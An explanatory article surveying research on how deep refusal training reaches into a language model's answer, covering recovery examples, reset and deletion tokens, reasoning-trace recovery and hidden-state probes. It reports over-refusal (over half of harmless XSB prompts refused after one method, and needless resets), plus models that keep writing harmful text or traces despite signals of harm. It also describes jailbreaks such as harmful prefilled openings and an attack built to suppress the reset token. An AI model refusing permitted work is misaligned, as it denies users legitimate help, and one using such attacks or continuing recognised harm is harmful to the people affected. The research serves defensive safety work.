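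Young derives a remedy that resembles recovery examples. It penalizes the model at every position for failing to turn to refusal after a harmful prefix. Beyond the horizon, a model that responds optimally to this penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusing. Adding 5 would raise a 1% chance of refusal to 60%. If the penalty shrinks by 1% per token, the added amount falls to about 1.8 by token 100, which would raise the same 1% chance to only 6%.

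Refusal may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, which carry information between token positions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and that finding such components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

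### A staged curriculum

Changing the order of training examples can deepen their effect without any recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They began with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had lost their built-in refusals, so any refusals had to come from the new training.

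To rank the pairs by difficulty, Kumar and colleagues had each starting model answer every prompt. They then measured whether its answer $\hat{y}$ was closer in meaning to the safe answer $y^+$ or the unsafe answer $y^-$:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

Here $e$ is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine is higher for more similar texts. A high $m$ marks an easy pair. Training went through three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Each stage began with its easier pairs and added harder ones more and more slowly, so that about half were in use a quarter of the way through.

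The method also replaces the reference model with the current model between stages. Preference optimisation scales its gradient by $\sigma(-\beta k)$, where $k$ measures how much more the model favours the safe answer over the unsafe one than the reference does. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.1, this weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when $k$ reaches 30. Replacing the reference resets $k$ to zero and returns the weight to 0.5.

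To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much training had lowered the probability of each token:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Over positions 20 to 100, the log-probability of unsafe tokens fell by a mean of 3.3 with ordinary preference optimisation and 9.0 with the staged curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the ordinary method and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. Both methods used the same loss, which counts against Young's stronger conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep refusal.

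However, a model can suppress the tokens of one unsafe answer without refusing, because the probability can move to other unsafe wording. Total suppression roughly tripled in all three models, but the rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening fell by different amounts: from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3, from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi, and only from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama-3.

On ordinary harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. Gradually adding harder pairs gave 9.7 points of improvement when used alone, while stages with a new reference but random order within them gave about 4.5. Even with the extra depth, refusals of harmless prompts stayed at or near zero on XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording.

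### Deciding before the reply begins

Qiyao Ma and colleagues took the opposite approach in *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026. They reasoned that if a short stretch at the start determines the rest of an answer, training should put an explicit decision there. Their model first writes a line assessing what the user is trying to do, then a line containing either COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then begins its reply.

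Training for this behaviour used conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages, mixed with an equal share of harmless ones. A rule sets the reward without a judge. The model gets 1 if its decision in the final turn matches the known type of the conversation, and 0 otherwise. The reply must not be empty, or the model could get the reward without answering. A second version uses a judge and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

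| Rule-based version | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five test sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Training made both models much safer, but they refused more than half of the prompts in XSB, which, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. These refusals come before the reply, so the user loses the whole answer rather than just the end of it.

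Further tests indicate that safety depends largely on the decision line. When Ma and colleagues removed this line from the judge-scored version but kept the assessment, safety against attacks written by people fell below that of the original model. When they wrote REFUSE into the decision line of an untrained model, the model gave a safe reply in all 104 test conversations. Writing COMPLY there made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained ones still gave many safe replies, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

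That protection did not always reach far into the reply. Ma and colleagues forced the decision to REFUSE and then started the reply with harmful text. A few harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model held up well when the harmful text was short and weakened gradually as it got longer, while the trained Qwen3 model gained little. Still, because the decision comes first, serving software could read that line and withhold the reply before releasing any of it. This check doesn't help when the model wrongly decides to comply.

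### Depth in newer models

Newer models have not necessarily been harder to lead into a harmful answer. Bach and colleagues started each model's answer with a short agreeable phrase and had people grade what followed. They repeated the test after further training that made the tokens favoured by the base model less likely in harmful contexts and taught the model to imitate an exaggerated version of its own safety training.

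| Model | Year of release | Harmful answers, original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Llama-2, the usual example of shallow refusal, was by far the most resistant of the four models. Recovery examples worked almost as well on it as the new method, with a rate of 0.8%. Bach and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed after the training, but these tests would not reveal needless refusals.

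A short phrase tests only the first few tokens of an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested greater depths, using models they had trained on recovery examples that were all cut after exactly 50 harmful tokens.

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

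The percentages show how often the model failed to return to refusing. A continuation counts as a failure if its next 50 tokens contain no standard refusal phrase, even if it turned harmless, so the percentages are not comparable with the human grades above. Llama-3.1 did well up to the trained depth but failed about five times as often 25 tokens beyond it. As with Llama-2 in the original recovery experiments, the protection weakened beyond the lengths covered in training.

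All of these measurements come from models with about nine billion parameters or fewer, and the newest, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025. They do not show how far into an answer refusal training has an effect in the much larger commercial models of 2026.

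## Training a model to discard what it has written

Recovery examples teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, but the harmful text stays in the answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to erase it by generating a special reset token. The serving software then discards everything the model wrote before the token and returns only what follows, usually a refusal.

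The discarded text stays in the context while the model writes the replacement, so the model can still use it in the new answer. The method is designed for one reset per answer. If there are several, which is rare, the software keeps only the text after the last one.

### Teaching the reset

Safety training data often contains both a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the safe answer, but Zhang and colleagues also used the beginning of the unsafe one. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged the resulting prefix. Qi and colleagues had chosen the cuts in their recovery examples by length alone, so some of their prefixes probably contained nothing harmful.

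The classifier ensures that the prefix is recognisably harmful, but it doesn't find the shortest such prefix. Suppose an unsafe answer has 100 tokens and the classifier flags every prefix of 30 tokens or more. If all lengths are equally likely, the accepted cut falls on average at token 65, which is 35 tokens later than necessary. The examples therefore teach the model to reset after an answer has become harmful, but only weakly teach it to do so immediately.

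Write $u$ for the unsafe prefix, $\rho$ for the reset token and $\oplus$ for joining texts. The fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\rho \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus u)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to reset after the unsafe prefix and then give the safe answer. As with recovery examples, the loss does not reward the model for writing the prefix. The second term trains the model in the ordinary way to give safe answers from the first token.

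Direct preference optimisation follows, with two kinds of pair. Here $s$ is a random prefix of the safe answer, and the sign $\succ$ means that training favours the answer on its left:

$$u \oplus \rho \oplus y^+ \;\succ\; y^- \qquad\qquad y^+ \;\succ\; s \oplus \rho \oplus y^-$$

The pair on the left rewards a needed reset, and the pair on the right penalises a needless one. The accepted answer on the left contains unsafe text, $u$, but training does not make $u$ more likely. Both answers in the pair begin with $u$, and the loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, so the contribution of $u$ cancels. The loss therefore compares only resetting after $u$ with carrying on.

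The same cancellation exposes a weakness in the pair on the right. After the shared prefix $s$, the rejected answer resets and then turns unsafe, so the model can learn to avoid it because of the unsafe ending rather than the reset. No pair penalises a model for abandoning one safe answer to write another. Zhang and colleagues mention the possibility of such a pair but did not try it.

Llama Guard 2 filtered out about 90% of the original safety data, leaving 1,367 pairs. The researchers mixed these with 12,260 general helpfulness pairs. In early experiments, an even split between safety and helpfulness data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

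### Results on 1,033 harmful prompts

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, because earlier safety training would have confounded the comparison. They trained control models on the same data without the reset token. The test used 1,033 prompts from four public sets, and the models always generated the most likely next token. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the text that remained after any reset.

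| Training | Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, answers with a reset | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | Gemma-2-2B, answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no reset token | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training, no reset token | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning and preference training with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

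With both stages of training, the reset token cut Llama's unsafe answers from about 54 to about 15. The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, but in the results table that figure is Gemma's rate after reset training. Gemma improved less, and on one of the four sets its unsafe answers rose from 5 to 8 out of 100.

Fine-tuning alone achieved little because the models rarely reset on text they had written themselves, though they had learned how to. The fine-tuned Llama reset 66.7% of the time when an attacker inserted a compliant opening, but on ordinary harmful prompts it reset in only 0.2% of answers and left 4.8% unsafe. Preference training closed most of that gap.

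Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the unsafe prefixes and graded the final answers, so any kind of harm it tends to miss would be missing from both the training and the score. The models' helpfulness did not clearly suffer. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

The benefit was larger when the software drew tokens at random, as most products do. Llama's unsafe rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without the reset token, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with it. A persistent user could still get an unsafe answer. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the reset-trained Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% for the control.

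Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. Inserting an agreeable opening succeeded 85.0% of the time against the control Llama and 2.6% against the reset-trained one. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack on the reset that searches for a string of characters to keep the reset token improbable at every position. This attack succeeded on 21.0% of prompts against the reset-trained model and 73.0% against the control.

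AutoDAN, an attack that evolves long role-playing prompts, still worked 37.0% of the time, although Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers to the attack. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model must have reset and then written something harmful again. This can happen because the prompt that caused the bad start remains after a reset. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could block these cases by responding to any reset with a fixed refusal. But then the user would get no answer whenever the model reset needlessly.

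### Needless resets and their cost

Needless resets were common on the safety prompts. Llama reset in half of its answers, although only one in twenty of the control model's answers was unsafe. In one published sample, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length. One would expect this, because the training never penalised replacing one safe answer with another.

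A needless reset is a mild form of false stop, because the model still answers. The user waits longer, and the provider wastes the computation used on the discarded text. On the safety prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about one second on average and cut useful tokens per second by about 12%. On everyday requests the models almost never reset, so the slowdown was slight.

Providers can adjust the trade-off without retraining by lowering the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148, so a reset probability of 99.9% would fall to 87%, and one of 50% would fall below 1%. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and left safety at a similar level, so the resets that kept answers safe were probably ones the model was nearly certain to make, or could still make a few tokens later. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

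### Text that the reader has already seen

All of these safety figures rest on the assumption that nobody has read the discarded text. That is true in the paper's design, because the software removes the text "when generation is complete" and only then returns the answer. A product that streams sends text as the model writes it, so if Llama writes 60 harmful tokens and then resets, the reader has already received all 60. In such a product, the method helps only if the software has withheld the text or the reader has not yet looked at it.

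The measured delay of one second also relies on hindsight, because it runs to the first token that survives, and a reset could come at any point while the model is writing. A product that never shows discarded text would have to hold an answer back until it ends or a reset occurs. The design assumes only one reset, so the software could stream everything after it. Users would therefore wait longest for harmless answers, which contain no reset.

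One compromise is to withhold only the latest text. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the most recent 40 tokens hidden from the user while a separate guard model checked the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard flagged the answer, the software deleted the hidden tokens and had the model continue from the point before them. Text already shown to the user stayed on the screen.

Their experiments also show that deletion alone does little. Without intervention, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 12.3% of test prompts. Deleting the flagged text and letting the model try again lowered the rate to 10.1%, since the model tended to produce similar text again from the same prompt and earlier text. The rate fell to 4.5% when the model first had to write a short self-criticism, beginning with an apology, and continue from that. The reset token partly avoids this problem because the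 model has learned to follow it with a safe answer and the mistake remains in its context.

When a model has been trained on recovery examples, the reader can see it change course. On a live stream, the reader sees as much harmful text as with a reset, but also learns that the earlier text was a mistake. With a reset that clears the screen, the reader gets no explanation unless the replacement text includes one. Discarding is clearly better only when the software has withheld the text, because the reader then sees none of it. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) separates detection from removal by training a model to generate a warning token at any point in a harmful continuation. The token marks the text as harmful without erasing it.

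### Deleting only the last stretch

A full reset is wasteful when most of an answer is good. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, give the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and a single offensive comment. Their model could correct only the comment. It generated a token that opened a correction, repeated the offending passage word for word so that the software could locate it, and then wrote a replacement. Repeating the passage took extra time and meant generating the harmful text twice.

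In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) replaced the repetition with a count of the tokens to delete. The model generates one token for the type of violation and another for this count. The software removes that many tokens from the displayed text and continues with whatever the model writes next. Compared with the older format, this saved about 73 tokens per corrected answer, or roughly three seconds at typical speeds. The team presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, before its wider release in February 2026.

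To create training examples, the researchers took good answers from the model they were about to train and inserted a harmful passage at a random point where it fitted the context. Because they had the original continuation and knew the insertion's length, they could tell exactly how much the model should delete and how it could go on. The older method used another model's answers, and training on them lowered quality so much that the resulting model won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary one. A model trained on the new examples won 49.4%.

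Inserted passages differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so a second stage used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Another language model checked these answers for harmful passages and assessed whether each deletion was justified.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Wrote harmful text and did not delete it | −1 |
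| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly or unsafely | −0.2 |

Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, this scheme directly penalises deleting harmless text. Let $q$ be the probability that the latest passage is harmful, and suppose that every justified deletion leads to a good continuation. The average reward is then $q - 0.5(1-q)$ for deleting the passage and $(1-q) - q$ for leaving it. Deleting has the higher average reward when $q$ exceeds about 43%, so the scheme favours deleting some passages that are slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

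The scheme has two odd features. First, a safe answer and a successfully corrected one earn the same reward, so these scores discourage harmful text only insofar as the model might fail to correct it. The researchers added a separate penalty for repeating violations from the training examples. Second, an answer that is still harmful after a deletion loses only 0.2, a fifth of the penalty for one that was never corrected.

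Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to nine billion parameters. On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, ordinary models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time. Fine-tuning on the inserted passages lowered this to 14% to 17%, and the reinforcement learning stage lowered it to 1% or 2%. In a harder test, the researchers placed harmful material in the middle of an answer that had begun innocently. Ordinary models then failed 68% to 81% of the time, while fine-tuned models failed 3% to 6%. Reinforcement learning gave no further improvement on this test.

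In another experiment, the researchers prevented one trained model from generating its deletion tokens, and its rate of harmful answers on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%. The model had evidently learned to delete most harmful text rather than avoid writing it, and it seems to have done this in roughly 17 of every 100 answers. A product that displayed each token immediately would have shown readers that text before the model deleted it.

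Sel and colleagues say the software can correct a live stream "by maintaining a small buffer", but they do not give its size. If the model deletes $X$ tokens and the product withholds the latest $B$, readers have already seen $X - B$ of the deleted tokens when $X$ is larger than $B$. With a 40-token buffer and a 60-token deletion, they have seen 20. Because the model generates the passage before it determines $X$, no fixed buffer can guarantee that readers see none of the deleted text.

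Even with a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time rather than about 98%, the trained models gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the LMSYS requests. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed, but these tests do not measure needless deletions. The experiments also do not compare partial deletion directly with the full reset. Partial deletion should help most in long answers with one bad passage. It helps little when the whole answer serves a harmful purpose, because the only safe option is then to delete everything.

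### Turning back inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. If a product hides the trace, the model can make a mistake and correct it before the reader sees anything. But a bad start to the trace can also affect the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of traces from a small, unsafe model and had larger models continue from them. The safety score of one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%.

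RECAP is a reinforcement learning method that starts some of the model's reasoning traces with a flawed opening. The inserted reasoning leads toward compliance when the request is harmful and toward refusal when it is harmless, so the model also practises overcoming needless caution. The reward depends only on the final answer. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without inserted openings, RECAP raised safety scores on disguised attacks by an average of 21 points and helpfulness scores on harmless requests that sound alarming by about 8.

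RECAP's openings come from other models and stay fixed, while the model in training changes and makes new mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) uses the model's own mistakes instead. The model learns to change direction within the trace. Despite its name, the method has no reset token and deletes nothing, so the unsafe reasoning stays in the trace.

During training, the streaming classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream labels every token of each trace. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first of them and stores the prefix. The store holds 256 prefixes and drops the oldest when it is full, so the prefixes reflect the model's current mistakes. The model then continues from each stored prefix 16 times. A continuation scores 1 if the final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, also helpful, and 0 otherwise.

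Training compares each of the 16 rewards $r_i$ with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If only four of the 16 continuations recover, each of those four gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. A rare recovery therefore changes the model much more than a single failure does. If all 16 recover or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, so the software skips the prefix.

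The researchers trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 3,000 requests, half of them harmless. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 56.0% of the time before training, 80.2% after RECAP and 95.1% after Self-ReSET. After Self-ReSET, it complied with 96.4% of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 98.8% before training. The RECAP figure comes from the Self-ReSET team's reconstruction of the method, because the original code was not yet available.

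A further test started each model from its own unsafe reasoning, cut off at different lengths, and measured how often the final answer was safe. DS-Qwen-7B and DS-Llama-8B are small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen-7B | None added | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
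| DS-Qwen-7B | RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| DS-Qwen-7B | Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| DS-Llama-8B | None added | 17.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| DS-Llama-8B | RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| DS-Llama-8B | Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 7.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
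| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

Qwen3-8B recovered almost as often from a complete unsafe trace as from a short one, so it could recover much deeper into an unsafe output than Llama-2's recovery training had reached. DS-Qwen-7B lost nearly half of its protection over the same range, so the method does not make every model's refusals hold up as the unsafe trace gets longer. When attackers gradually introduced harmful aims into innocent-looking reasoning, DS-Llama-8B gave safe answers only 37% of the time, up from 0% before the training.

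Some of these failures may come from the classifier. The researchers compared its labels with those of GPT-4o on 2,935 partial traces. When the classifier flagged a trace, it was right 94.2% of the time, but it missed 904 of the unsafe traces, or about 35%. The mistakes it misses never enter the store, so the model never practises recovering from them.

Like RECAP, Self-ReSET rewards only the final answer, so a model can receive the full reward for a trace that contains harmful instructions and ends in a refusal. This kind of reward may leave many traces unsafe. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), when researchers removed the part of training that covered the reasoning, 50.0% of traces on WildJailbreak remained unsafe, as did 29.0% to 40.3% on two other test sets. A product that displays the trace would show readers the unsafe content even when the answer is a refusal. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive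 Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes a reward that depends on the safety of both the trace and the answer.

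## Whether a model recognises harm in its own unfinished answer

Recovery examples and reset tokens require further training. Any-Depth Alignment, which Jiawei Zhang and colleagues released in October 2025, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and interrupts the answer. Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens into the middle of harmful answers, the models often refused. They concluded that safety-trained models "inherently know when their continuation is harmful" but do not act on it. The method did well in their tests, but the tests do not establish that conclusion.

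### Inserting the start of a reply

Because refusals normally come right after this header, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that training had tied refusal to its tokens, which they call safety tokens. The first version of their method, rethinking, has four steps:

1. The model writes its answer as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 100 tokens.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer and adds the header to the copy. It reuses the model's stored calculations for the earlier tokens, so the model does not have to process them again.
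3. The model writes up to 20 tokens after the header.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. At each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. The software takes the hidden state $h$ at one of the inserted tokens and calculates a score:

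$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The software stops the answer if $s$, the estimated probability of harm, is too high. This classifier is called a linear probe because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues used about 30,000 conversations to find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They cut each answer at 500 tokens and took an example every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples.

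### Refusals after up to 2,500 harmful tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. To get long harmful answers, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a GPT model's safety training. They then started each tested model's answer with up to 2,500 tokens of the GPT model's text. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, as the range over four sets of harmful requests.

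| Defence | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Header with rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

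The probe stayed near 100% at every depth in all nine models. It also caused few false stops, flagging 1.8% of harmless answers on one reasoning benchmark and at most 0.3% on six others. The 0.4% on XSTest evidently leaves out Gemma's own refusals, since the probe cannot reverse them, but a user would still encounter them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states are not available to outsiders. They could therefore use only rethinking, and imitated the header by adding a second assistant message containing the word "assistant". Claude's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% as the harmful opening grew longer, but with the added message it was at least 90% at every length.

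On an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe check took about 25 milliseconds however long the answer was, roughly the time needed to generate one token. A separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to reread a 10,000-token answer. Checking every 100 tokens therefore adds about 1% to generation time with the probe and up to 20% with the guard model. Checking every 25 tokens raises these figures to 4% and 80%.

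### What the probe detects

Zhang and colleagues observe that hidden states at the inserted header separate harmful answers from harmless ones better than hidden states at ordinary generated tokens do. They infer that the model has already judged its answer harmful, but that this judgement has no effect until the header elicits it.

The probe was over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, but a probe can score that well without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on models' hidden states for user requests. One for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on requests from the datasets it was trained on, but caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in its training data. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about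 making bread. The classifier was right on only 20.6% of one rewritten set because it had learned the typical phrasing of dangerous requests.

Zhang and colleagues' probe could also have learned to recognise one model's writing style rather than harm. The harmful answers in its training data came from the same altered GPT model that wrote the harmful openings for the test, while the harmless answers came from public collections. The GPT model favours openings such as "Absolutely, here is a comprehensive and highly detailed step-by-step guide".

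A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. The tested models wrote the harmful answers themselves, in response to four kinds of attack on 50 requests. The software checked each answer every 25 tokens. The table shows the attacks' average success rate.

| Model | No defence | Header with rethinking | Header with probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
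| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe stopped nearly all of these answers, though an attack counted as stopped no matter how late the probe flagged it. The low rate of false alarms on XSTest also suggests the probe wasn't just responding to alarming words. Wang and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of that benchmark's harmless prompts.

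But Granite Guardian did about as well from the text alone, so the harm in these answers was plain from the words. Any hidden state that summarises the words well would also contain that information, whether or not the model had judged if they were harmful.

### The signal at ordinary tokens

In every model, probes on the most recently generated token were less accurate than probes on the header. Ordinary tokens may still contain information about the whole answer, but it may be harder to extract from any one of them because a token's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token.

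In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's hidden states over the first 32 tokens of an answer and found a clear signal of harm. They compared harmful answers with harmless ones to find a "harmfulness direction", a pattern in the hidden state that is stronger when the text is harmful. One attack rewrote dangerous requests so that the model's hidden states did not register them as harmful. The pattern still appeared once the model was writing the harmful answer, though it was weaker when the attack disguised the request as computer code.

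The header is thus a convenient place to read the signal, but not the only one. The next section describes a deployed safeguard that reads ordinary tokens. Chua and colleagues also found that the pattern associated with refusal became active during some harmful answers, yet the models kept writing. They suggest that the pattern appeared too late to change the answer because the prompt had already set its direction.

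### Information that a model does not use

A probe can extract information that has no effect on the model's output. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a simple example. A small network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three internal values:

$$a = i + j, \qquad b = i + j + k, \qquad c = k$$

A probe can recover $i+j$ perfectly from $a$, but changing $a$ would not change the network's output, $b$. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only for generating hypotheses about what a network uses.

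Real models show the same gap to a lesser degree. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and listed the 100 most aligned with the probe and the 100 that most influenced the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing a set of shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing an equal number aligned only with the probe changed 6%.

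A medical experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise harm without acting on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 were dangerous. The model flagged 65 of these. A probe on its hidden states gave a dangerous case a higher score than a harmless one 98.2% of the time. When the researchers pushed the hidden states toward those of correctly flagged cases, the model caught only 19 of the 79 it had missed. The 98.2% figure may be somewhat inflated, because doctors wrote most of the dangerous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages.

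### An old judgement or a new one

The inserted header may also cause the model to judge the answer harmful, rather than reveal a judgement it had already made. The model computes the hidden state at the header from all the preceding text, but only after the software adds the header. Zhang and colleagues found that several refusal-related features in Gemma-2 were almost inactive while the model continued one harmful answer, and that their activation rose sharply at the inserted header.

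The header also matters in ordinary conversations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two positions in the prompt. Those at the end of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last of the special tokens after the request clustered by whether the model would refuse. Inserting those tokens partway through an answer probably makes the model decide again whether to comply, this time with the harmful text in its context.

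However, the results for Ministral show that the header contains more than this decision. Attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time with rethinking but only 2.0% with the probe. The hidden state must therefore have differed between harmful and harmless answers even when the model continued without refusing, so in this limited sense a model can recognise harm without stopping.

Most likely, the hidden states of the earlier tokens contain the necessary information, and the header causes the model to gather it in one place. The experiments don't show that the model had classified the answer as harmful or harmless before the interruption.

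Models also don't always recognise harm when asked directly. *GrandGuard* (2026), which covers chatbots for elderly people, reports that models shown their own unsafe answers identified a violation in at most 40.2% of cases. In Zhang and colleagues' attack tests, 62.5% of attacks still succeeded when Qwen2.5 was asked whether its answer was harmful.

### Agents that identify a danger and continue

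Experiments with agents separate recognition from stopping more clearly, because researchers can ask a model about an action and also watch what it does. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which two facts were harmless separately but dangerous together. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

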